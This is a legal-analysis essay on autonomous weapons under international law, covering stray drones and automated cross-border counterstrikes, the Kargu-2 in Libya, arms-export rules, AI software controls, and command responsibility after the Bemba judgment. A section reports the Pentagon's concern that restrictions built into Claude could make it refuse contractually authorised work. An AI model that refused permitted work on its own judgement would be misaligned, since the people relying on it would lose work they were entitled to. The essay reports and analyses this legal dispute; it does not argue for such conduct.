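Suppose a country at war sends autonomous drones to hunt tanks near its enemy's border with a neutral state. One drone loses its satellite signal and crosses into the neutral state, where it misidentifies a combine harvester as a tank and kills the farmer. Buchan thinks Article 2(4) requires no intent, but he also distinguishes three kinds of intent it might require. The table applies these four possibilities to the farmer's death and, for comparison, to a missile launched across a border by a technical fault.

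| What the state must have intended | Is the farmer's death a use of force? | Is the accidental launch a use of force? |
|---|---|---|
| To hit that particular target | No | No |
| To use force against that state | No | No |
| To use force against someone | Yes | No, because nobody intended to use force |
| Nothing | Yes, if its conduct caused the death | Yes, if its conduct caused the harm |

Most scholars who have examined intent choose the second test, so for them the neutral state has not suffered a use of force. But that conclusion can change with the number of drones. If the army launches 200 drones a night and each has a 2% chance of straying across the border, the chance that at least one will do so on a given night is about 98%. Buchan accepts that a state can be said to intend an effect that is virtually certain to follow from what it does. After a few such nights, the army could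 not easily call a death across the border unintended. One problem with relying on foreseeable risk, as Just Security points out, is that Russia might be using force against its neighbours whenever it launches drones that it knows Ukrainian jamming may divert, and Ukraine might be doing the same to the Baltic states.

The neutral state may shoot down any other drones that enter its airspace. It probably may not lawfully bomb the launch site after one death, since the incident is small and nobody aimed the drone at its territory. It would also have to show that force was necessary when a telephone call might be enough to stop the launches. If the other government refused to stop them and drones kept killing people, its claim to self-defence would be stronger. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court considered whether a series of incidents could together amount to an armed attack, but found that those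 before it did not.

Nobody in the launching state judged whether force against the neutral state was necessary. The launching state's officers may have had good reasons to fight their enemy, but those reasons don't justify killing a farmer in a country that had not attacked them.

Autonomy also makes it harder for the neutral state to work out what happened. Governments infer intent from a weapon's behaviour, as Poland did when it judged that the drones had not veered off course. A stray missile usually falls in a random place, but a stray autonomous drone may circle a farm and dive accurately at a vehicle, which looks deliberate. The launching state could help by releasing the drone's records quickly, but it might not want to reveal how the drone recognises tanks. If the enemy's jamming diverted the drone, the neutral state may also have a claim against the enemy. Just Security treats the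 jamming state's intent as the critical issue for that claim too.

### An automated defence that fires back

Now suppose that the owner of the air-defence battery near the border has linked it to missiles that can reach the other side. One night in peacetime, a dozen drones cross the border. The system shoots down several, calculates where they were launched and fires at the launch site, killing ten soldiers. This takes three minutes, and no official makes a decision during that time. The drones turn out to be unarmed and to have strayed because of jamming in another country's war.

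The missile is a use of force on all four tests. Officials intended the system to strike whoever launched the drones, and it did. Because no armed attack had occurred, the system's owner would have to base its plea of self-defence on its mistake. The United States also relied on a mistake after it shot down Flight 655, and several governments seemed to accept that a mistake could matter. The lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively suggested that an honest and reasonable mistake may excuse a defensive reaction on the spot. But in *Oil Platforms* the Court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and left no room for a state's discretion.

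Even if the law excuses reasonable mistakes, necessity would be hard to show. A duty officer could have called the neighbour, checked an ally's radar or waited to see whether the drones carried explosives. Polish commanders in November 2026 could watch a drone turn round and decide not to fire. The battery's owner had judged only in advance, perhaps months earlier, that drones of this kind would justify a strike. That judgement could not account for a war that had since begun next door, or for a warning about jamming that the neighbour had sent an hour before. Belarus sent Poland such a warning in September 2025.

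The need for speed is the best argument for automated defence. It justifies firing automatically at an incoming missile, but not at the site that launched it, because a strike on the site can usually wait for a decision. A mobile launcher might escape in the meantime, but that would not make the incoming missile more dangerous. If more launches were imminent, a strike across the border could be necessary, but somebody would have to judge whether they were.

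The neighbour could reasonably treat ten dead soldiers as an armed attack. It would not need to strike back if the battery's owner immediately admitted the error and switched the system off. But if the neighbour had a similar system, its missiles might already be in the air. Each government would have programmed its weapons only for defence, and each could say that the other's weapons had fired first at something it was entitled to protect. Officials would then have to stop a fight that none of them had decided to start, with as little time as leaders have after a nuclear warning.

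### Whether the Charter presupposes a human decision

The UN Charter does not expressly require a person to make the decision to use force. Katie Johnston argues in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026) that how or why a state makes that decision is irrelevant to the law on resorting to force. In her view, whether there has been an armed attack does not depend on whether a human or an AI initiated the force, or on whether either was mistaken. *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence* similarly finds no legal ground for ruling out the use of autonomous weapons in self-defence in advance. Their legality depends on how people programmed them and whether people activated them in proper circumstances.

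*Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity* goes much further and proposes letting AI lawfully authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not yet imminent. Most governments do not accept that even a president may strike so early, so the proposal would change the law on self-defence as well as who applies it.

Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, asks whether weapons that start hostilities without human oversight can meet requirements such as legitimate authority and right intention. These requirements come from the just war tradition in ethics, and the Charter does not list them. But the law gives some support to a similar idea. A state must report its self-defence to the Security Council, and in *Nicaragua* the Court said that a missing report might indicate whether the state itself was convinced that it was acting in self-defence.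 A government that learned of its own strike only afterwards could hardly have been convinced of this when the missile was launched.

Both sides can use the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was instant and left "no moment for deliberation". One side can argue that a machine's lack of deliberation doesn't matter if the law expects none. The other can reply that Webster also wanted proof that warning the people on board would have been impracticable or useless, which somebody has to consider before attacking, even if only briefly.

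Johnston's position fits the Charter's text better. Cabinet deliberation does not make an unnecessary strike lawful, and a strike that was necessary does not obviously become unlawful because software launched it. Still, the state must prove necessity, which for a cross-border strike usually depends on what another government intends and whether it would stop if asked. The Charter doesn't forbid a state to run a system that makes this decision, but until the system can judge those things reliably, the state risks breaking the Charter whenever it fires.

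### What a wartime rule would leave open

A human-control rule that applied only in armed conflict would cover the drone that killed the farmer, because the army launched it as part of a war. Limits on where and how long the drone could operate, and a way to deactivate it, would protect people across the border as well as civilians in the war zone.

The rule would not cover the battery in peacetime, and it might not apply after the missile landed either. Most lawyers think an international armed conflict begins when one state uses armed force against another, but the ICRC's commentary on the Geneva Conventions excludes force used by mistake. The neighbour could therefore lose ten soldiers without being able to invoke the rule.

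Even in wartime, an attack could comply with IHL and still violate the Charter, because IHL applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war. The launch site is a military objective, the soldiers are combatants, and no civilians are nearby. An officer who checked all this before approving the missile would have exercised the control that IHL requires without having to consider whether the country was entitled to fire at all.

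The Geneva wording, "international law applicable in armed conflict", would not clearly add the question of who must decide to use force. In resolution 79/239, adopted in 2024, the General Assembly affirmed that the UN Charter applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, but it did not specify who must make that decision. States could adopt a short rule that no system may fire across a border in response to an incursion unless an official with the authority to order force has considered that incident. Two neighbouring states could agree to this rule, and set up a telephone line between their air-defence centres, without waiting for a wider treaty.

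## The Kargu-2 drone in Libya and the law on arms transfers

The law on arms transfers applies to the state that supplies a weapon, even if that state never takes part in the fighting. Its best-known case about autonomy comes from Libya. In 2020 Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east, was fighting the UN-recognised Government of National Accord in Tripoli. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) contains a paragraph on Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions, and many newspapers took that paragraph as the first report of machines hunting people by themselves.

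### What the Panel reported and what it left open

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a quadcopter with a warhead that crashes into its target. A soldier can steer it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. The Panel wrote that after the government's forces went on the offensive in late March 2020, armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. According to the Panel, the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

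This describes what the munitions could do. The Panel did not identify any strike that a Kargu-2 had carried out without an operator. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) notes that the Panel also did not specify whether a Kargu-2 had killed anybody. Al-Monitor dated the attack to March, but the Panel gave no date for it and first identified the munition in Libya on 27 May.

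Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the ICRC, reprints an article from The Verge in which two specialists disagree about the Panel's paragraph on the attack. Zachary Kallenborn thinks it "heavily implies" that machine learning was used in the attack. Jack McDonald thinks it is clear only that someone could use the Kargu-2 this way, and adds that howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. The Verge also reports that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from the drones, but in the Panel's text those words directly follow a mention of his Pantsir air-defence systems and seem to refer to those systems.

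STM denied that the munition had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, stressed an operator's role in pressing a button (EurAsian Times). In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the head of Türkiye's defence-industry agency said the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. Both men had an interest in denying the report, and Libyan units might not have followed the Turkish procedure.

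By 2026 the company was advertising such a capability. STM (2026) reported that 20 Kargu drones had destroyed targets at a Turkish military exercise and called the operation "fully autonomous". That phrase may not mean that no human was involved. In an earlier live-fire test, one operator gave a single command and the drones divided themselves among three targets, according to Defence Industry Europe's *STM conducts Türkiye's first live-ammunition swarm UAV test*. Neither event shows how anyone used the Kargu-2 in 2020.

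### The arms embargo

The Panel did not need to find out how the Kargu-2 had chosen its targets, because the Security Council had ordered all states in 2011 to prevent the supply to Libya of "arms and related materiel of all types". The Panel listed the Kargu-2 as a transfer that violated this embargo and named Türkiye as responsible. The same table lists howitzers, armoured vehicles and a diving course for the government's forces. It also lists an Israeli-made Harpy, a munition from the 1980s that finds and attacks radars by itself. The Harpy is more clearly an autonomous weapon than the Kargu-2, but it attracted much less attention.

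The Council imposed the embargo under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member and has priority over other treaties. Türkiye's November 2019 military agreement with the Tripoli government therefore could not authorise arms deliveries. Some states had deployed forces with that government's approval under a later resolution urging them to fight terrorism, but the Panel considered that the embargo prevailed. The Panel's findings are evidence for the Council's sanctions committee, not judgments. Türkiye, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates did not give the Panel the details it had requested about their supply chains.

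On 10 June 2020 three Turkish frigates stopped an EU naval mission from inspecting a cargo ship, which unloaded in Misrata the next day. The UN Panel of Experts called the embargo "totally ineffective". In its latest report, which covers the period to February 2026, the Panel again found continuous breaches, by Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026).

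A human-control rule would add nothing to a complete embargo, but it could matter for the exceptions. The Council permits some security and disarmament assistance to Libya, for example, and could exclude weapons that can attack without an operator from that assistance. Making the ban itself depend on autonomy would weaken it, because violations would be harder to prove. The Panel could establish that Kargu-2s had reached Libya without knowing which mode anyone had used.

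### How a state decides on an export

The Arms Trade Treaty also applies where there is no embargo. Türkiye had signed but not ratified it when the drones reached Libya, so it only had to refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose.

Even for full parties, the treaty may not cover a drone like the Kargu-2. It lists eight categories of arms, from battle tanks to small arms. States may use their own definitions for most of these, as long as the definitions cover at least what the UN Register of Conventional Arms covered when the treaty took effect in 2014. The Register's missile category then included remotely piloted vehicles only if they could deliver a warhead at least 25 kilometres away. Its combat aircraft category covered aircraft with fixed or variable wings, and its attack helicopter category covered helicopters that fire weapons, not those that are weapons themselves. Many governments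 still license small attack drones under national lists.

Suppose one such government receives an application to export 500 loitering munitions to a state that is fighting rebels in inhabited farmland. An operator has to approve each attack. The munitions also have a locked autonomous mode, which the manufacturer could unlock later by sending the buyer a software key.

Officials begin with Article 6, which requires them to refuse in three situations:

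- The transfer would violate a Security Council measure, such as an embargo.
- It would violate another treaty obligation of the exporting state, particularly one on arms transfers.
- The exporting state knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

If none of these applies, the officials assess under Article 7 whether the arms would contribute to or undermine peace and security, and whether the buyer could use them to commit or facilitate serious violations of IHL or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. They must also take into account the risk of serious violence against women and children. Then they consider ways to reduce the risks, and refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

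Say they estimate a 4% chance that the buyer will commit a serious violation of IHL with the drones if operators always approve the attacks, and a 40% chance if it uses the autonomous mode. They also estimate a 50% chance that the buyer will get the mode unlocked. The overall risk is then 22%, and most of it comes from a mode the buyer has not yet received. If the manufacturer removes the code before delivery and the licence requires fresh approval for updates, the chance of autonomous use might fall to 10%, and the overall risk to about 8%.

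If both states joined a treaty that made any use of the autonomous mode without an operator's approval a serious violation of IHL, officials would no longer need to guess how often that mode would lead to unlawful deaths.

| What the manufacturer delivers | Risk under existing law | Risk under the human-control treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that nobody can unlock | 4% | 4% |
| Drones with the autonomous mode locked | 22% | 52% |
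| Drones without the code, updates need approval | 8% | 14% |

The decision depends on what "overriding" means. Switzerland and Liechtenstein declared that they must refuse an export if a violation is more likely than not, even after measures to reduce the risk. On their reading, officials could approve the locked drones under existing law but would have to refuse them under the human-control treaty. New Zealand declared that it would refuse an export if the risk was substantial, so it might well refuse the drones under either.

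If the treaty also banned transfers of such weapons, Article 6 would require states to refuse them without weighing the risks. In September 2026, the GGE's chair deleted the paragraph that came closest to such a ban. A non-binding rule would only add one more factor to the risk assessment, though it could prompt officials to ask the buyer who will approve attacks.

The Arms Trade Treaty deals badly with the software key because it covers weapons, their ammunition and the parts needed to assemble them, but does not mention software. If the manufacturer sends the key three years after the export, the treaty probably requires no new decision. When a government learns of new risks after approving an export, Article 7 only encourages it to reassess. Officials would need to put the condition about updates into the original licence and have some way to check that the buyer had not written its own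 autonomous mode.

### Whether targeting software counts as arms

Export-control regimes cover more software than the treaty does. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Türkiye, the United States and Russia, agree on lists of weapons and sensitive goods and apply them through national law. The munitions list includes software specially designed or modified to operate listed weapons, as well as software that enables ordinary equipment to perform a listed weapon's military function. A program that lets a military drone recognise and attack vehicles, or an update that unlocks that function, should therefore need a licence.

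A general-purpose AI model is different because nobody designed it specially for a weapon. If a company trains it further to pick targets for a drone, the new version probably becomes controlled, but the original does not. Wassenaar's lists generally exempt software in the public domain, so the company could publish the original model online without a licence, and a buyer could download it and do the military training itself.

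At the start of 2026 Wassenaar's lists had no entry for AI models as such. In January 2025 the United States had announced its own licence requirement for exporting the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on chips by agreeing to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The 2025 rule would have applied to models according to the computing power used to train them, which has little to do with weapons. A drone's recognition software, for example, can run on a small onboard computer.

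Under European Union law, authorities can require a licence for unlisted civilian software if it may be intended to be built into weapons in a country under an arms embargo. This could cover a recognition model exported to Libya. Remote access is harder to control. If a foreign army sends drone images to a model on an American server, it receives only the model's output, so rules on exporting software may not apply, although the United States separately licenses military assistance to foreign forces.

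A human-control rule could give these lists a better criterion by classifying software according to what it lets a weapon do. States could control any program that enables a munition to select and attack a target without an operator, however small the model. They would still have to decide how to treat civilian tracking software, since a drone that can follow a cyclist for a film crew needs few additions to attack one.

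### Aiding another state's violation

A supplier may also be responsible for helping a buyer break the law. Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility makes a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it committed the act itself. The International Court of Justice has treated this rule as customary law, so it can bind states outside the Arms Trade Treaty. According to the Commission's commentary, the supplier must also intend to facilitate the wrongful act, and its help must contribute significantly to it. Lawyers disagree about whether intent is necessary when a supplier knows what will happen.

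Libya shows how limited Article 16 is. Nobody has established that the Kargu-2 strikes were unlawful. Soldiers who retreat without surrendering remain lawful targets, as do military supply convoys. If the Libyan government committed no violation, Türkiye could not have aided one. If Turkish soldiers operated the munitions, Türkiye would be directly responsible for any violation, but the Panel did not specify who the operators were. Article 16 is also hard to apply to Haftar's foreign suppliers, because it concerns aid to states and he did not represent one.

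Under a human-control treaty, the buyer's use of the locked mode could itself be a wrongful act that the supplier had helped to commit. Article 16 would apply only if the rule bound both states, because the same act would have to be wrongful if the supplier committed it. The age of the sale would not by itself excuse the supplier. A government that approves a software key while knowing that the buyer intends to run the drones unsupervised gives new aid, and it knows much more than it did when it licensed the drones.

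The 1949 Geneva Conventions also require states to "ensure respect" for the rules, which many lawyers read as a due diligence duty on states that supply arms. In April 2024 the International Court of Justice declined Nicaragua's request for emergency measures against German arms exports to Israel, but it reminded all states of their obligations to avoid the risk that arms they transfer might be used to violate the conventions.

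### What companies must do

Under the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate. A company should identify the harm it might cause, contribute to or be linked to through its products, act to prevent it, check whether this worked and explain publicly what it did. This responsibility exists whatever governments require, so an export licence would not excuse STM from asking how its customers use the Kargu. States should also take extra steps to prevent abuses by companies they own. This protection is rather weak in STM's case because its owner had political reasons to deliver the drones.

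The Panel applied a similar standard to companies that carried goods to Libya. It found that cargo plane operators should have discovered that their cargo was military. It was more lenient towards a Japanese shipping company that had delivered over 600 civilian vehicles for Haftar's forces, which could convert them into gun trucks. The company could not reasonably have known that this breached the embargo, but the Panel told it to improve its checks. Reasonable checks by the maker of the locked drone would include asking why a buyer wants the key.

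The EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence makes some of these expectations binding on very large companies. But it excludes the distribution of weapons and other controlled goods once a state has authorised the export.

### Anthropic's contract limits

Companies can also impose their own limits by contract. Anthropic, an American company that makes the Claude AI models, prohibited its customers from using them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. In early 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, pressed Anthropic to change those terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the necessary oversight did not exist, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14,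 No. 2*.

The government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which let it keep the company's products out of defence work. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August a federal court in California struck one down, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

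The department's argument was about reliability. It feared that Anthropic might use the restrictions it builds into Claude to stop the model from doing work that the department considered authorised by contract. The majority found this fear reasonable. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version it had already delivered, but the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory issue updates.

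A foreign government could apply the same reasoning to the locked drones. If the manufacturer can change how a weapon behaves after delivery, the buyer has a security reason to insist on holding the key itself. If the buyer gets the key, the exporting state loses the safeguard it relied on.

Anthropic argued that the statute required malice, that the government had milder options, and that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that companies could otherwise face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days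 later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Other federal agencies may still use it under this ruling.

The appeals court did not have to decide whether autonomous weapons need human control. The government can reasonably argue that a private company should not decide how an elected government's armed forces fight. Companies that sell to armed forces will also find it costly to insist on conditions their competitors do not impose. Hours after the government announced its action against Anthropic, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the department. According to Varella, OpenAI's contract reportedly bars the use of its AI to "independently direct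 autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

That clause protects only as much as the law or policy behind it. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in March 2026, a few weeks after the dispute became public, the American delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The department could therefore argue that nothing currently triggers the clause. If the United States joined a treaty that required human control, the contract would forbid OpenAI's models from directing a weapon without such control. Anthropic would then have been asking the department for little more than compliance with the law.

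## The Bemba judgment and the criminal liability of commanders

Export rules and company contracts can limit who gets an autonomous weapon, but criminal law is used to punish people who misuse one. The best-known modern case about a distant commander is that of Jean-Pierre Bemba, whom the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted in 2016 for crimes his troops had committed in a neighbouring country, and acquitted on appeal in 2018. An officer who sends out autonomous weapons is also far away when they kill, but the rule under which the judges tried Bemba assumes that the killers are people.

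### Bemba's troops in the Central African Republic

Bemba led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), a political party with its own army, from the north-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October 2002 he sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president put down a rebellion. Some of them murdered, raped and pillaged before they withdrew in March 2003.

The trial judges convicted Bemba under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, without finding that he had ordered these crimes, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Article 28 makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control, which in criminal law means the practical ability to prevent or punish what those forces do. Commanders are liable only if they knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take "all necessary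 and reasonable measures" to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them to the competent authorities.

Bemba had taken some measures. He set up an inquiry, which led to the trial of seven soldiers for stealing minor items and small sums of money. He made a speech to his troops, wrote to the UN's representative in the country and sent two missions to look into the allegations. The trial judges found these measures grossly inadequate. The inquiry had not pursued reports of rape, and one of the missions had interviewed people while armed MLC soldiers walked among them. The judges listed other steps Bemba could have taken, such as training his troops properly, dismissing officers who condoned crimes, keeping soldiers away from civilians and withdrawing earlier.

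### Why the appeal judges disagreed

The Appeals Chamber reversed the conviction on 8 June 2018 by three votes to two. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), the majority ruled that many of the criminal acts were outside the charges. That left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. The majority also found that the trial judges had made serious errors in assessing the measures Bemba had taken.

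The ICC's full judgment in *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) sets out the majority's view of a commander's duties. Article 28 "is not a form of strict liability", and commanders cannot be blamed for failing to do something beyond their power. They may weigh costs and benefits, including the effect on their military operations, and may choose the least disruptive measure that they can reasonably expect to work. Trial judges must say specifically what a reasonably diligent commander would have done in the same position, and must not reason from hindsight by comparing a list of crimes with a list of things the commander might have done.

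The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties Bemba faced as a "remote commander" whose troops were in a foreign country. His investigators had relied on local people who knew the language and the addresses. The trial judges had also ignored his claim, which the prosecutor did not dispute, that he had asked the country's prime minister for an international inquiry. His wish to protect the MLC's reputation did not by itself make his measures inadequate. Judges could blame him for the poor results of an independent inquiry he had set up only if they found that its shortcomings were serious, that he knew about them, and that he had the authority and practical means to correct them.

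Judges Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański, in their *Dissenting Opinion*, would have upheld the conviction. They pointed out that two of Bemba's missions had worked inside the Central African Republic at the height of the fighting, so distance had not prevented him from investigating, and that the use of local investigators showed he could overcome the difficulties. In their view, Article 28 punishes commanders for omissions rather than actions, so the majority should have looked harder at what he had failed to do. They also objected that the majority had overturned the trial judges' findings because of doubts about a small part of the evidence, without working out for itself what he should have done.

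Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that distinctions based on a commander's location would let remote commanders shirk their duties. A lawyer in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the words "all" and "necessary" imply high expectations, and that the majority set quite a low standard. But the judgment doesn't make distance a defence. The majority accepted that Bemba's difficulties had not completely prevented him from investigating, and it criticised the trial judges for not assessing how much those difficulties had limited him. Distance therefore matters only to the extent that it reduces what a commander can do.

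On that reading, distance would be a weak defence for an officer in charge of autonomous weapons. Bemba depended on others to find out what had happened in another country, but an officer with a working data link can often read a drone's records, narrow its target profile or ground the whole fleet from a desk. Other parts of the majority's reasoning would help the officer more. After a bad strike, the officer could keep the drones flying while engineers corrected the software, if it was reasonable to expect the correction to work. If the correction failed, prosecutors would have to show that the officer knew it had. They would also have to identify the particular setting that a diligent officer would have changed, which may be impossible without the drone's records.

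### One strike and three suspects

Suppose two ICC member states are at war, and one of them sends 60 autonomous drones to hunt ammunition lorries behind the front. A colonel approved the mission, the area and the target profile. A lieutenant launches the drones. An engineer at a private company trained the software that recognises lorries. One drone mistakes a water tanker for an ammunition lorry and kills nine people queuing beside it.

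Two war crimes in Article 8 of the Rome Statute could apply: intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The Statute has no general crime of indiscriminate attack. Bo and colleagues note that such a crime has no international definition, and that states have not made it a crime to neglect precautions.

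Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty. When pre-trial judges confirmed the charges against Bemba in 2009, they held that Article 30 does not cover recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk.

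Suppose the colonel had read a test report in which the software attacked a civilian vehicle in 5 of every 100 engagements. A 5% risk for each drone is far from virtual certainty. But if all 60 drones attack something, the chance of at least one attack on a civilian vehicle is about 95%, and the colonel should expect three. A prosecutor could argue that the whole mission was a single attack, so the colonel was almost certain that civilians would die. The prosecutor would still have to show that the expected harm was clearly excessive in relation to the destruction of about 57 ammunition lorries, and it might not be.

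A much higher error rate could prove intent to attack civilians. In 1995 Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, ordered rockets fired at Zagreb from so far away that they could land about a kilometre off target. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the choice of that weapon against a city as evidence that he meant to attack civilians, and convicted him. A colonel would be in a similar position if he released drones into a busy town and they could not tell lorries from buses.

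Article 25 covers people who commit a crime themselves, jointly or through another person, and people who order it or help with it. If the engineer secretly programmed the drones to attack water tankers, she could be guilty of committing the crime through soldiers who suspected nothing, because Article 25 does not require the people she used to be guilty too. Prosecutors would also have to link her work to the armed conflict, which could be difficult if she did it years earlier. If she was only careless, she is not guilty under the Statute. If she knew the army planned to attack civilians and delivered the software anyway, her guilt might depend on whether she wanted to help. Aiding a crime requires that purpose, but for contributing to a group's crime, knowing what the group intends can be enough.

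The lieutenant launched the drones at what she believed were lorries. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. The case is harder if she sees the queue on her screen, has time to press a working abort button and decides not to. By then she knows what will happen, but she has already launched the drones, and Article 25 has no general rule on omissions. The negotiators removed a draft rule on omissions in 1998. A prosecutor could argue that launching and supervising the drones were one continuous act. The case would be much simpler if the drones had needed her approval to fire, because giving approval is an act.

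Prosecutors would like to use Article 28 against the colonel, because it covers commanders who "should have known" of crimes. The *Separate opinion* of Van den Wyngaert and Morrison, two of the judges who acquitted Bemba, stresses that this is fundamentally different from knowing. But Article 28 also requires that forces under the commander have committed crimes. The drone can't commit a crime, and the lieutenant hasn't committed one because she made an honest mistake. The colonel therefore isn't liable under Article 28.

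Some lawyers have suggested treating the weapon as a subordinate. The ICC probably could not do so, since Article 22 forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Article 28 applies if people use the drones criminally. If lieutenants widened the drones' target profile to include every vehicle on the road, and the colonel should have noticed but did nothing, the judges would ask the same questions about the colonel's measures as they asked about Bemba's.

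### Whether human crews leave the same gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that an army may not justly use a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He thought that truly autonomous weapons failed this test.

People who use ordinary weapons can also escape criminal liability for serious mistakes. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building. American military investigators found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, and the armed forces disciplined 16 people. But the investigators did not consider the attack a war crime because it was unintentional, and nobody stood trial.

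The investigators in Kunduz could identify people who had made particular mistakes, so a law that punished recklessness would have given prosecutors somebody to consider charging. In the case of the water tanker, the engineer may have tested the software properly, the colonel may have chosen the profile carefully and the lieutenant may have watched attentively. Changing the law can help only if someone took an unjustified risk, or if courts are willing to convict people who are not to blame. If nobody took such a risk, the state may still be responsible and the victims' families may get compensation, but nobody should be convicted of a crime.

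### Proposals to widen criminal liability

States could make recklessness sufficient for the war crime of attacking civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in 2003, in its judgment on Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. It held that an attacker acts "wilfully" if he is reckless about whether the targets are civilians. For ICC members, it would be easiest to write a lower standard into a specific crime in Article 8, because Article 30 allows exceptions. Such an amendment would bind only the states that accept it. An amendment to Article 30 itself would bind all members, but only after seven-eighths of them had ratified it.

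A recklessness standard would expose the colonel to prosecution for ignoring a test report, but judges would have to decide which risks were unjustified. All attacks near civilians carry some risk, and IHL permits many of them. If human pilots made such mistakes in 8% of attacks, a colonel who used drones that made them in 5% would be the more careful commander. Officers might still avoid the safer weapon if prosecutors could cite its error rate from a test report but nobody had measured the pilots'.

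Recklessness requires consciously accepting a risk, so it would also leave out people who never thought about it, such as a colonel who was careless and never opened the test report. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison made a related point about the MLC's senior officers, whose passivity might have resulted from "incompetence, cowardice, indifference".

Liability for omissions would cover more of these people. A state could make it a crime for someone with a duty to supervise an autonomous weapon to fail, intentionally or negligently, to prevent an unlawful attack. This would apply to the lieutenant who saw the queue and let the drone continue, and to a colonel who left the fleet in the air after two similar strikes. German law has a comparable offence for commanders who fail to supervise their soldiers properly, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison if the failure was intentional and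 three if it was negligent. The German offence requires a crime by a subordinate, but a legislature could instead require an unlawful attack by the weapon. A conviction for poor supervision would also describe the colonel's fault more accurately than one for attacking civilians.

The main objection is that this could be unfair to the operator, for example if the lieutenant was watching 20 drones and had eight seconds to react to a blurred picture. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. An army could add a nominal approval step so that there was always someone junior to prosecute.

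The Bemba majority's principle that nobody is to blame for what they had no power to do would protect the lieutenant. Her duty should extend only to what a competent operator could have done with the same screen and the same eight seconds. Whoever decided that one person could supervise 20 drones may also have failed in a duty, and a fair law would allow prosecutors to charge that person instead.

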